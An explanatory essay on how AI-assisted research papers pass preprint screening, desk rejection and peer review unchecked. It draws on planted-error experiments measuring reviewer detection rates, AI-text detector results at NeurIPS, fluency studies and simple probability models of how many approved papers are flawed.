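# Plausible but unchecked AI-assisted papers: how unsound work gets approved and what checking would catch it

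## What does approving a paper certify, and what has AI changed?

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, its authors agree on a text. They often post it online as a preprint, a version other researchers can read before any journal has judged it. An editor decides whether to send the paper for peer review, in which other researchers in the field read it and advise the editor to accept or reject it. Each of these people vouches for the paper to some extent, and any act of vouching, from a co-author's consent to an editor's acceptance, counts as an approval.

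Many papers now in this process are AI-assisted, meaning that an AI model supplied a substantial part of the ideas, analysis, proofs or text, and one or more people take responsibility for the result. Some report important discoveries. Others contain unchecked claims, which nobody competent has tested in a way that could show them to be false. An unchecked claim may still be true, but a checked paper and an unchecked one can look the same. Readers learn little from the word "published" unless they know what the people who approved the paper did and didn't check.

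### From draft to acceptance

Suppose a theorist and a programmer coauthor a manuscript on a new way to train image classifiers (programs that label photographs). They claim that the method makes classifiers more accurate, offer a theorem to explain why, and report experiments that measure the gain. An AI model wrote most of the code and most of the prose.

The authors are the first to approve a paper, when each consents to its submission. Thomas Dietterich, who heads the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, said in May 2026 that every author who signs is responsible for all of the content, however it was produced (reported by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 in *AI代写论文露馅？*, 2026). In practice, though, the theorist reads the proof, the programmer looks after the code, and neither normally repeats the other's part. Some journals ask for a statement of who did which work, but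 these statements don't record who checked it.

Next the authors upload the paper to arXiv. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Cutts's *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (2026) describes how about 300 volunteer moderators then screen submissions for minimum standards. They do not check whether the theorem is true. arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, which a critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) contrasted with checking their quality. However, 404 Media reported a one-year ban for authors who leave incontrovertible evidence that they never checked an AI model's output, such as a reference to a work that does not exist or a chatbot's note telling the author to fill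 in the real numbers.

The authors now submit to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal run by volunteers. The action editor, the researcher who handles the paper, has one week to decide whether it suits the journal and follows the guidelines. Turning it down at this point, before any reviewer has seen it, is called a desk rejection. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026), Reiter, an editor at the computational linguistics journal TACL, says an editor spends 10 to 15 minutes on this check. The editor rejects a paper that they cannot understand in that time or that looks very unlikely to be accepted. A second editor confirms each of these rejections, except those about formatting. Reiter concedes that unusual papers fare worse than incremental ones. In 15 minutes an editor can notice that an argument is incoherent, but cannot follow a long proof or open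 a dataset.

Some venues do properly check at this stage whether a paper's references exist. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, the program chairs checked every flagged reference by hand, at least three people looked at each affected paper, and the chairs desk-rejected papers with confirmed fabricated references, according to ICLR (2026).

If our manuscript survives, it goes to reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes them as mostly graduate students, postdoctoral scholars and junior professors, nearly always unpaid. At TMLR, they judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers in the field would learn something. They read the text, compare it with what they know, and look for gaps in the reasoning and missing comparisons. They usually do not re-run the code, re-derive the proof from scratch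 or ask for the raw data. Many conferences collect code. For example, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set the code deadline for its 2027 meeting three days after the deadline for full papers. Submitting code makes a re-run possible but does not show that anyone did one.

Peer review developed around an assumption that Dahl (2026) spells out in *Is Growth Always Good News?*: the author produced the work and can defend its claims, locate its sources and explain its methods. A reviewer who can assume this only has to look for what a competent author might have overlooked. In studies with deliberately planted errors, reviewers still missed many of them.

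Last, the action editor weighs the reviews and the authors' replies and accepts the paper. Editors seldom add a test of their own. Acceptance therefore certifies that a few people who know the field read the manuscript and found no reason to reject it. It does not certify that anyone other than the programmer or the AI model ran the experiment, and usually no one else has.

### Plausible, checked, correct, important

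Readers tend to take "peer-reviewed" to mean that a paper's claims are plausible, checked, correct and important. A claim is plausible if a competent reader finds nothing obviously wrong with it, and checked if someone competent has tested it by a method that could have shown it false. It is correct if it is true, whether or not anyone has checked it, and important if it would change what others in the field do or believe.

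Suppose one reviewer of the image-classifier paper worked through the proof line by line and confirmed that the theorem holds. Suppose also that some of the test photographs had slipped into the training set, so the classifier had been trained on some of the answers, and that this accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. The main experimental claim is then false and unchecked, though it is plausible and would be important if true. Finding the fault would have required comparing the two sets of image files, a short job that nobody in the chain of approval was responsible for. It is therefore risky to call a whole paper "checked", since it may contain dozens of claims and the checking may have reached only some of them.

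Venues differ in which of the four properties they ask about. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* deliberately leave out importance, so a sound but modest result can pass. The editors avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and mark outstanding work with separate certifications. Many conferences ask reviewers to score novelty and soundness together, so a low score may mean only that the result is dull.

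### A cheap manuscript and an expensive check

Before language models, a manuscript that looked competent took months to write. The author had to know the field's literature and notation well enough to use them. That didn't prove the claims, but it was evidence of effort and knowledge, and authors who put in that effort had usually tested their results along the way. An editor with fifteen minutes could rely on that evidence. Now an AI model can draft the same pages in an afternoon, but a person still needs as long as before to follow a proof or audit a dataset.

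A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of submitted manuscripts whose authors checked their claims, and assume that all of these look competent. Let *q* be the chance that an unchecked manuscript looks competent too. Among the competent-looking manuscripts, the share that somebody checked is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With invented numbers, if half of all authors check their work (*p*), and all checked manuscripts but only one unchecked manuscript in ten (*q*) look competent, then 91% of the competent-looking ones are checked. If *q* rises to nine in ten, the share falls to 53%, so a competent appearance gives almost no information about whether the work was checked. If easier writing also draws in more people who do not check, so that *p* drops to a quarter, the share is 27%. Neither drop requires any author to become less careful.

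Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use, thinks most authors who let an AI model draft their text don't believe they are doing anything wrong, since they can think of it as help with the writing. By contrast, hiring a paper mill (a business that sells ready-made papers) means finding a vendor and paying, which an author knows crosses a line. Dahl thinks the belief that AI drafting is innocent makes the effect on research worse, because it spreads more easily than bad intent. The chairs of one track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, write in NeurIPS (2026) that anyone who submits AI-generated text for review passes the work of verifying it to the reviewers.

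The load has risen steeply. At TMLR, submissions tripled in the year to June 2026, and the share that editors desk-reject went from about 6% in 2023 to about 53% in 2026, 机器之心 reported from the journal's announcements. Papers with a single author rose thirteenfold. Those papers skip the first approval in the chain altogether, since there is no co-author to consent. Other counts, including those in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) and Hullman's *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), point the same way:

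| Venue and measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, submissions in a month | 17,271 (November 2022) | 40,363 (September 2026) | Cutts |
| NeurIPS, submissions in a year | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | NeurIPS |
| ACL Rolling Review (computational linguistics), submissions in a cycle | 10,518 (January 2026) | 17,087 (May 2026) | ACL Rolling Review |
| ACL Rolling Review, reviewers | 8,633 (January 2026) | 10,636 (May 2026) | ACL Rolling Review |
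| TMLR, days to receive 500 submissions | about 60 | 19 (2026) | Hullman |
| ScholarOne journals, desk rejections per acceptance | 1.69 (2022) | 2.49 (2025) | Dahl |

Five hundred submissions in 19 days is nearly 800 a month. When TMLR opened in 2022, it had recruited enough editors and reviewers for 150 a month. Even if editors desk-reject 53% of submissions, about 370 a month still go out for review. AAAI handled its own surge by recruiting. Its 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, of which roughly 23,000 remained after policy compliance checks, and it expanded its program committee to over 28,000 people, almost three times the previous year's number, according to AAAI (2026). Journals find it harder to recruit reviewers. Across ScholarOne, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in the latest count, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges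 in Peer Review* (2026). arXiv now limits submissions per author instead.

We can't tell from submission counts how much of this growth is unsound work. Dahl found that submissions to the smallest journals on ScholarOne grew 81% in a year, compared with 20% at the largest. That difference could reflect low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at journals with weak screening, but Dahl grants that it also fits honest growth in new fields. Desk-rejection figures measure quality more closely, but they also rise when editors become stricter, and they omit unsound papers that editors didn't catch.

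Editors do recognize many of these papers as weak. *More Versus Better* (2026), by the AI task force of the journal *Organization Science*, reports that submissions have risen 42% since late 2022 while the quality of the writing has declined. *More Versus Better, Part III* adds that editors desk-reject AI-written papers overwhelmingly. Reiter finds the sentences in such papers acceptable but the paragraphs disconnected. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI adds "a kind of gloss" while the underlying argument falls short. When a TMLR editor met researchers who had submitted some of the papers due for desk rejection, several could not answer basic questions about their work. All this evidence comes from manuscripts that failed to convince somebody, so it would not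 include an unsound paper whose paragraphs do connect, and models write more coherently each year.

### What an AI-text detector can show

Because reading time is so short, venues have turned to software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. The best-documented case is the 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS, where authors argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. The chairs had required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. They ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector, and 273 out of 969 (their table has 971), or 28.2%, scored 100% for AI writing.

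Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if every window includes sentences written by a person, and the chairs caution against reading the score as the share of words generated by AI.

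The result also depends heavily on window size. With windows of about 100 words, the share of papers at 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.16%, and the share at 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Short windows give the detector less text to work with, so the lower numbers can't simply be taken as correct. As a test, the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but with 100-word windows none did, and the average was 91%. So 28.2% may overstate how many papers were AI-written throughout, and 2.16% very probably understates it.

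The detector, Pangram, did well on the coarser question of whether AI did much of the writing. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored as high as 50%. In trials on only ten short passages, Pangram flagged those that a model had written outright and none that a model had only proofread or lightly edited. The chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions and asked for evidence about another 123. Reiter thinks it is bad practice to reject a paper on a detector's score alone, and TACL's editors check each case by hand.

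None of this shows whether a paper is right. A detector responds to style, so it will flag a true theorem if a model wrote it up and pass a false one if a person did. Nor is AI use evidence of error, since in 2026 AI models also found correct proofs for mathematical problems that had long been open. But when a paper scores high, readers can no longer infer from its good prose that the author is knowledgeable. The NeurIPS chairs accept that someone could use AI responsibly and personally verify every line, but they object that a reader cannot see this from the text. They therefore asked the 123 for a version history showing the paper before the AI edits, just after them and at submission, along with an analysis showing that the model had added no new substance and that people had verified the final text.

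## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Researchers have measured this by planting a known number of errors in a real or invented manuscript, sending it to a journal's reviewers and counting how many they report. The share of planted errors that a reviewer reports is the detection rate. In the three best-known experiments, all at medical journals, reviewers on average reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

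### The planted-error experiments

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. The paper contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, the reviews reported about a third of the major errors. Of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 to have it revised and 15 to accept it. Those who wanted to reject it had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who wanted to accept it. About two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

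The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a similar test in the same period. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. They got 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two of the weaknesses each. Nobody found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the literature. The study tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are or when they must sign their reports, but neither made a difference to the number of weaknesses found.

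The largest experiment tested whether training improves peer review. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 BMJ reviewers to review three papers over most of a year. Each paper described a randomized trial and contained nine major and five minor errors that the team had inserted. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, a second used a self-taught package, and a third received no training. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The averages over all groups come from a second report on the same experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008).

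| Experiment | Serious errors planted | Mean number found | Recommended rejection | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 10 | about 3.4 | 59% | not tested |
| Godlee and colleagues, BMJ | 8 | 2 | odds half as high when reviewers did not know the authors | not tested |
| Schroter and colleagues, BMJ, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | similar in all groups | before training |
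| Same trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 76% untrained, 84% workshop, 92% self-taught | 2.96 and 3.14 found, against 2.13 untrained |
| Same trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 74% untrained, 91% self-taught | 3.18 and 3.37 found, against 2.71 untrained; not significant after adjustment |

Two to three months after training, trained reviewers found nearly one more major error than untrained ones, but still missed about six of the nine. Six months later the advantage had shrunk, partly because the untrained group had improved with practice. Around four in five trainees had expected their reviews to get better. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review with evidence up to April 2022, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, and calls the evidence low-certainty. Its estimate rests on a single trial of 418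 reviewers, apparently the third round at the BMJ, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Longer experience doesn't obviously help either. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) followed 306 reviewers through 2,856 reviews and found that academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal mostly didn't predict how highly editors rated a review. Schroter's team, however, cite earlier observational work that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. Editors' ratings aren't counts of errors found, so statistical training may improve detection without raising those ratings.

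### Do these experiments undercount?

Reviewers can notice more errors than they write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, who had unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers, wrote in a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered a closer look if the journal wanted one. Her review gave the journal enough reason to reject the paper, but it counted as catching only three errors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, likewise mention journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw early in a paper so that they can stop reading.

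Stopping early can't fully explain the missed errors. The BMJ reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. The most visible flaw in all three papers was biased randomization, meaning the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments properly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The 15 reviewers who wanted to accept the migraine trial show the same pattern.

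The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the number of errors reviewers caught. Schroter's reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more or less careful than usual. Some looked up the original articles and either assumed the work must be good or realized that someone had tampered with it and searched harder.

The rejection rates may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because a paper with nine major errors is much easier to reject than a paper with one. A reviewer who has a 30% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, will miss a lone error 70% of the time but will miss all nine only 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Most reviewers rejected a manuscript full of major errors, but they might not have rejected the image-classifier paper, where a single leak of test photographs into the training set invalidated an otherwise respectable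 study.

Newer tests are scarce, and the two most striking ones used readers instead of a journal's assigned reviewers. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, asked 687 academics and 113 psychology students to rate the quality of a study from its abstract. For 393 of them, the abstract gave a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) of less than .001, when the test statistic beside it implied about .01. Three of them identified the error. Average ratings were practically the same with and without the error, yet participants rated the importance of error-free statistics at an average of 6.07 out of 7.

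That result is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had asked the participants to look for errors. They had to name three aspects that influenced their rating, and an abstract is a poor substitute for a full paper. Still, it suggests that busy readers rarely recompute a number unless prompted. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial's figure that 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies.

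### What reviewers miss, and why

Reviewers do best on design flaws that textbooks and courses on appraising trials teach them to look for, such as biased randomization. Schroter's team warn editors in particular about errors concerning a study's context, which roughly means its rationale and its place among earlier work. To catch these, a reviewer has to know the literature or go and read it. To catch an unsupported conclusion, a reviewer has to compare it with the results, which most of Baxt's reviewers evidently didn't do.

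Reviewers miss errors partly because they have limited time. In the BMJ trial, trained reviewers spent about 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers about 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. That's enough to read a short trial report carefully, but hardly enough to recalculate its tables as well. More time wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, though, because all three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two and found no fewer errors in it.

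Some errors can't be found by reading the paper. *Pandora's Box* (2024) describes a 2010 economics paper that promoted austerity as a way to reduce national debt and strongly influenced European financial policy. Three years later, a PhD student discovered errors in it while trying to replicate the findings with data the authors supplied. Someone who had only read the paper could have doubted the result but could not have located the errors. The authors admitted them but maintained that their conclusions were sound.

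Reviewers also trust that authors did what they report. If a manuscript reports that a statistician drew up the allocation list and sealed it in envelopes, a reviewer can judge whether that is a good procedure but has to assume that somebody followed it. Reviewers have to make the same assumption when an AI model has written a sentence about an experiment that nobody ran. The evidence suggests that this trust isn't mainly deference to well-known authors. Godlee's reviewers found about as many weaknesses when they knew who the authors were as when they didn't, and those who knew were, if anything, more inclined to reject.

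Reviewers can be less critical of a paper when it reports a positive result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a manuscript. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to make a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and they rated the methods higher in the positive version, even though the methods were identical.

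Finally, editors often choose reviewers to cover different parts of a paper. Augusteijn's team call this a sound strategy, and it usually is, because a theorist and an experimentalist together cover more of the image-classifier paper than two theorists would. But each part then has only one competent reader. If the theorist assumes that the experimentalist will check the data, and the experimentalist considers data leakage too elementary to ask about, the editor receives two favourable reviews and can't tell from them that neither reviewer checked the claim that turned out to be false.

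### When reviewers share a blind spot

A second reviewer helps most by noticing what the first overlooked. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* provides a rare measurement of how much readers' findings overlap. Three scientists each read 100 trial reports, taking a median of 23 minutes per report, and noted inconsistencies. A senior scientist then reviewed the findings, and a discrepancy counted only if all four agreed that the report offered no viable explanation. Just one of the three scientists had noticed 299 of the 479 discrepancies, two had noticed 78, and all three had noticed 69. The senior scientist found the remaining 33.

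So extra readers help a great deal, but their findings overlap more than chance would predict. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to see and the three had worked independently, a ratio of 299 to 78 would imply that all three found only about 7 of the same discrepancies, but they found 69. Some discrepancies must have been obvious and many others hard to see. When errors vary this much in difficulty, two reviewers will both miss an error more often than the product of their individual miss rates would suggest. Nobody can count the discrepancies that all four missed.

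Shared beliefs have a similar effect. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the peers of a researcher who draws bold conclusions from almost no data are other researchers who do the same. On this view, review shows only that a paper meets the standard of its subfield, which may be a bad one. Arthur's preliminary study of 45 reviewers and 12 articles, *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, provides a little evidence for this. The reviewers were good at finding errors in how a study was done but weak at finding errors in the background beliefs behind it. Twelve articles are too few to show how common this is, but adding more reviewers from the same field probably wouldn't help catch such errors.

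### How mathematicians referee a proof

In mathematics, a referee (the field's usual word for a reviewer) can in principle confirm a whole proof by reading it, because a proof has no hidden data. But following a long proof line by line can take weeks or months, and the work is unpaid.

Referees often check a proof's strategy first. They ask whether the approach could work, whether it would also prove something known to be false, and how it gets around the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts. They may try the theorem on a simple example. Then they closely read the one or two steps that contain the new idea and skim those that look routine. How much more they check varies a lot between journals and referees, and some check every line. A referee who reads for strategy can reject a hopeless argument quickly and can often tell that a result is probably true, but relies on the author for the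 routine steps. This is reasonable if the author has worked through them.

An error in such a step can go unnoticed for years, even in a famous proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, described one in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. Several groups of mathematicians had studied a paper he wrote in 1993 and used it in their own work. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated, but this was discovered only in 1999–2000, when Voevodsky lectured on the material and a colleague checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications. Outcomes like this are part of why mathematicians tolerate light refereeing. An expert's sense that a theorem is true is often right even when the written proof has a gap.

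Gehrunger (2026), in *AI reviews are the new normal*, states that peer review does not guarantee error-free mathematics. The post also describes a search in which an AI model looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 arXiv papers and reported major errors in about 6%. Because these were preprints, the figure gives a rough idea of how many flawed papers reach referees, not how many errors referees miss.

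### What an approval is worth

How far a reader can trust an accepted paper depends on both how often reviewers catch errors and how many submissions had errors. Let *e* be the share of submissions with a serious error, and *m* the chance that all reviewers miss it. Suppose reviewers reject every paper in which they find an error, and reject papers for no other reason.

Take 1,000 submissions, of which 300 have a serious error (*e* = 0.3), and give each paper two reviewers who work independently and each catch 30% of errors. Both miss a given error with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 147 of the 300 flawed papers get through, along with all 700 sound ones. Among the 847 approved papers, 147 are flawed, or 17%. In general,

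P(error | approved) = *em* / (*em* + 1 − *e*).

The inputs below are illustrative. The 30% detection rate is close to what the medical experiments found, but the 15% for overloaded reviewers is invented, and nobody has measured *e* for a typical journal.

| Situation | *e* | *m* | Approved papers with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers, each catching 30% | 0.3 | 0.49 | 17% |
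| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 0.3 | 0.70 | 23% |
| More flawed submissions, and independent reviewers who each catch 15% | 0.6 | 0.72 | 52% |

In the first situation, review is worthwhile because it lowers the share of flawed papers from 30% to 17%. A third independent reviewer would lower it to 13%. For two reviewers to lower it to 5%, each would have to catch about 65% of errors, roughly double the rate in the experiments.

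In the second, the other reviewer catches no additional errors. This can happen because both reviewers have the same training and blind spots, or because their expertise doesn't overlap, so only one of them can judge any given part of the paper. Two similar reviewers and two complementary ones may therefore both give an *m* near 0.7, though with the complementary pair a specialist checks each part.

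The jump to 52% in the third case comes mostly from the larger share of flawed submissions. If *e* were 0.6 and reviewers still caught 30% each, 42% of approved papers would be flawed. If *e* were still 0.3 and reviewers caught only 15% each, 24% would be. A journal whose reviewers are as diligent as before could therefore publish a much larger share of unsound papers if more of its submissions were unsound. For the same reason, a field with few errors can publish mostly sound papers even with weak checks. If 6% of mathematics papers had major errors and two referees caught 30% each, only 3% of approved papers would be flawed.

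The calculation assumes that reviewers reject papers only for errors, but rejections on other grounds don't necessarily change the percentage of accepted papers that are flawed. If reviewers also rejected half of the sound papers and half of the flawed ones as dull, the percentage would stay the same. It falls only if reviewers reject flawed papers more often on those other grounds. They probably did when careless work usually came in careless prose, since a reviewer could reject a messy paper without finding the error. When an AI model has tidied up the manuscript, that extra chance of rejection is lost.

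A more serious simplification is the formula's assumption that finding an error always leads to rejection. Reviewers often ask for a revision instead, and the authors then either repair the work or merely reword the claim. If they repair it, the formula is too pessimistic, because a flawed submission has become a sound paper.

### The defence of peer review

Someone can accept all of these numbers and still value peer review, because it wasn't designed to certify that papers are true. Augusteijn's team list its purposes as checking that research meets appropriate standards, helping authors improve it, and judging whether it is original and suits the journal. They also cite a survey in which 85% of academics said that peer review greatly helps scientific communication. Judged by those purposes, the BMJ reviewers did reasonably well. They missed most of the errors, but about three quarters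 of the untrained ones still recommended rejecting the second paper, and an editor who read two or three such reports would have known that it should be rejected.

It is less clear that review improves papers. The same paper cites research finding that papers change little between the preprint and the published version. A few of those changes could still matter a lot, such as a toned-down conclusion or a comparison that a reviewer insisted on adding.

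The stronger argument is that review before publication is only the first round. Once a paper is out, far more people can read it, some will try to build on it, and a few will ask for the data. That is how the PhD student found the errors in the austerity paper. A project called ERROR now pays reviewers to look for mistakes in the code, statistics and references of highly cited psychology papers, and adds a bonus for any they find. In mathematics, seminars and later papers also catch some errors, though slowly.

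This defence depends on readers doing quite a lot of work. They have to treat a newly published paper as having passed only a rough check, and find out whether anyone has since repeated the experiment, used the theorem in a way that would have exposed a mistake, or posted a correction. Someone about to rely on a single claim needs to find out whether anybody tested that particular claim. A specialist can often do this in an afternoon, but a doctor or a civil servant usually can't, and may have to act before anyone has done the later checks. European governments had three years to use the austerity paper before the student's corrections appeared.

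Later scrutiny also goes mainly to papers that attract attention. ERROR chooses highly cited papers, where an error does the most harm. A paper that few people cite may never be read carefully again after review, and more papers will be in that position if submissions keep growing faster than the number of people willing to check them.

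## Why does a fluent manuscript mislead competent readers?

A reviewer with two hours for a paper can't test every claim and has to decide which to take on trust. Good writing used to help reviewers decide, but AI models can now produce it whether or not anyone has done the thinking.

A manuscript can be fluent because it sounds expert, with the vocabulary and structure a specialist expects, or because it is easy to read. AI-drafted papers usually sound expert, but they are often harder to read than papers written by people. The idea that readers are misled because a text is easy to read therefore fits AI-drafted papers less well.

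### Good prose no longer shows careful work

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured what has happened to writing as a sign of quality. They took preprints posted between January 2023 and June 2024: about 178,000 from arXiv, 59,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 32,000 from SSRN, which covers social science and law. From word frequencies they estimated how many of the sentences in each abstract a model had written or altered, and they counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 10%. They measured style with the Flesch Reading Ease score, reversed so that a higher number means harder text:

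complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

This score depends mostly on word length. One extra syllable in every five words raises it by about 17 points, as much as making every sentence 17 words longer.

The team used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. Harder-to-read papers were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers were also harder to read on average. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, and when the team counted promotional words instead of syllables. It was much weaker when the team measured only sentence length.

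The reversal is statistically clear but small. The coefficients in Kusumegi and colleagues' supplement imply that, for an arXiv preprint with a 50% chance of publication, making the abstract 20 Flesch points harder to read raises that chance to 52% if people wrote it and lowers it to about 46% if an AI model helped. After adjustment for field and month of posting, the figures are 51% and 49%. An editor can therefore learn practically nothing now from a Flesch score, which was never very informative.

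The team conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak work, but their data show only that complex language is no longer a reliable sign of good work, not that it fools readers. Publication is itself a form of approval, so if elaborate AI-assisted papers were published less often, the language didn't hide their weaknesses from every reviewer. The data also end in mid-2024, before models that write and reason much better were available, and the detection method almost certainly misses authors who edited the model's text heavily.

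Losing prose quality as a cue has some benefits, because it was unfair to good scientists who write poor English. However, Kusumegi's team worry that editors will judge by the author's reputation and university instead, which would be unfair to many of the same people.

### Does easy reading make a claim more believable?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. According to one theory, people treat this ease as a sign of truth. If so, a smoothly written false claim would have an advantage before the reader considered any evidence for it.

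Early experiments supported the theory. Participants were more likely to believe a statement when its text stood out clearly from the background colour than when it was faint. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested this effect again in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't find them more believable. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

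Wording is closer to what an AI model changes in a manuscript. An experiment with 46 people found that they believed trivia more readily in concrete wording (a poet "wrote" a play) than in abstract wording (the play "is by" the poet), with an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons ran two replications for *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, each with about five times as many people and a plan registered in advance. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

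A related idea is that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, so readers would miss more errors in smooth text. The best-known evidence was an experiment in which 40 people solved trick maths problems more often when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no benefit from the harder font. Over more than 7,000 people, average scores were 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016).

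The evidence for an effect of repetition is stronger. Henderson and colleagues note that many studies have found that people believe repeated statements more than new ones. A paper typically states its main claim in the title, abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a reviewer has read that claim several times before judging it. But this was just as true before AI. The experiments also used trivia that few participants knew, whereas a reviewer usually has better grounds for judging a claim than how familiar it feels. Ease of reading probably explains little of why unsound papers get approved.

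### Equations impress readers who can't check them

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, came to suspect that his new colleagues admired mathematics they couldn't follow. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this on 200 American adults with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. Each person rated the quality of two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, from 0 to 100. Eriksson had chosen one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence referred to a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which neither original abstract mentioned.

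Eriksson then subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Each abstract included the equation for half the participants, so a general preference for one topic would largely cancel out.

| Participant's degree | Number of people | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
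| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, the "other" group and the sample as a whole. It was no smaller among the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, than among people who had read 10 to 100.

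The average gain of 4.7 points is modest compared with the standard deviation of 21 for individual differences. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and had no reason to puzzle over an equation. Most held a master's degree rather than a doctorate. Eriksson also cautions that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between the groups. The paper does cite an experiment with a similar pattern, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

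Editors often choose reviewers with different specialities, so a sociologist who reviews a paper's data may not be trained to judge its mathematical model, and may score the whole paper a little higher because the model is there. Before AI, an author needed some mathematical training to write a page of plausible equations. Now anyone can ask AI for one, including an author who understands the mathematics no better than the sociologist does.

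### The author is the first reader to be misled

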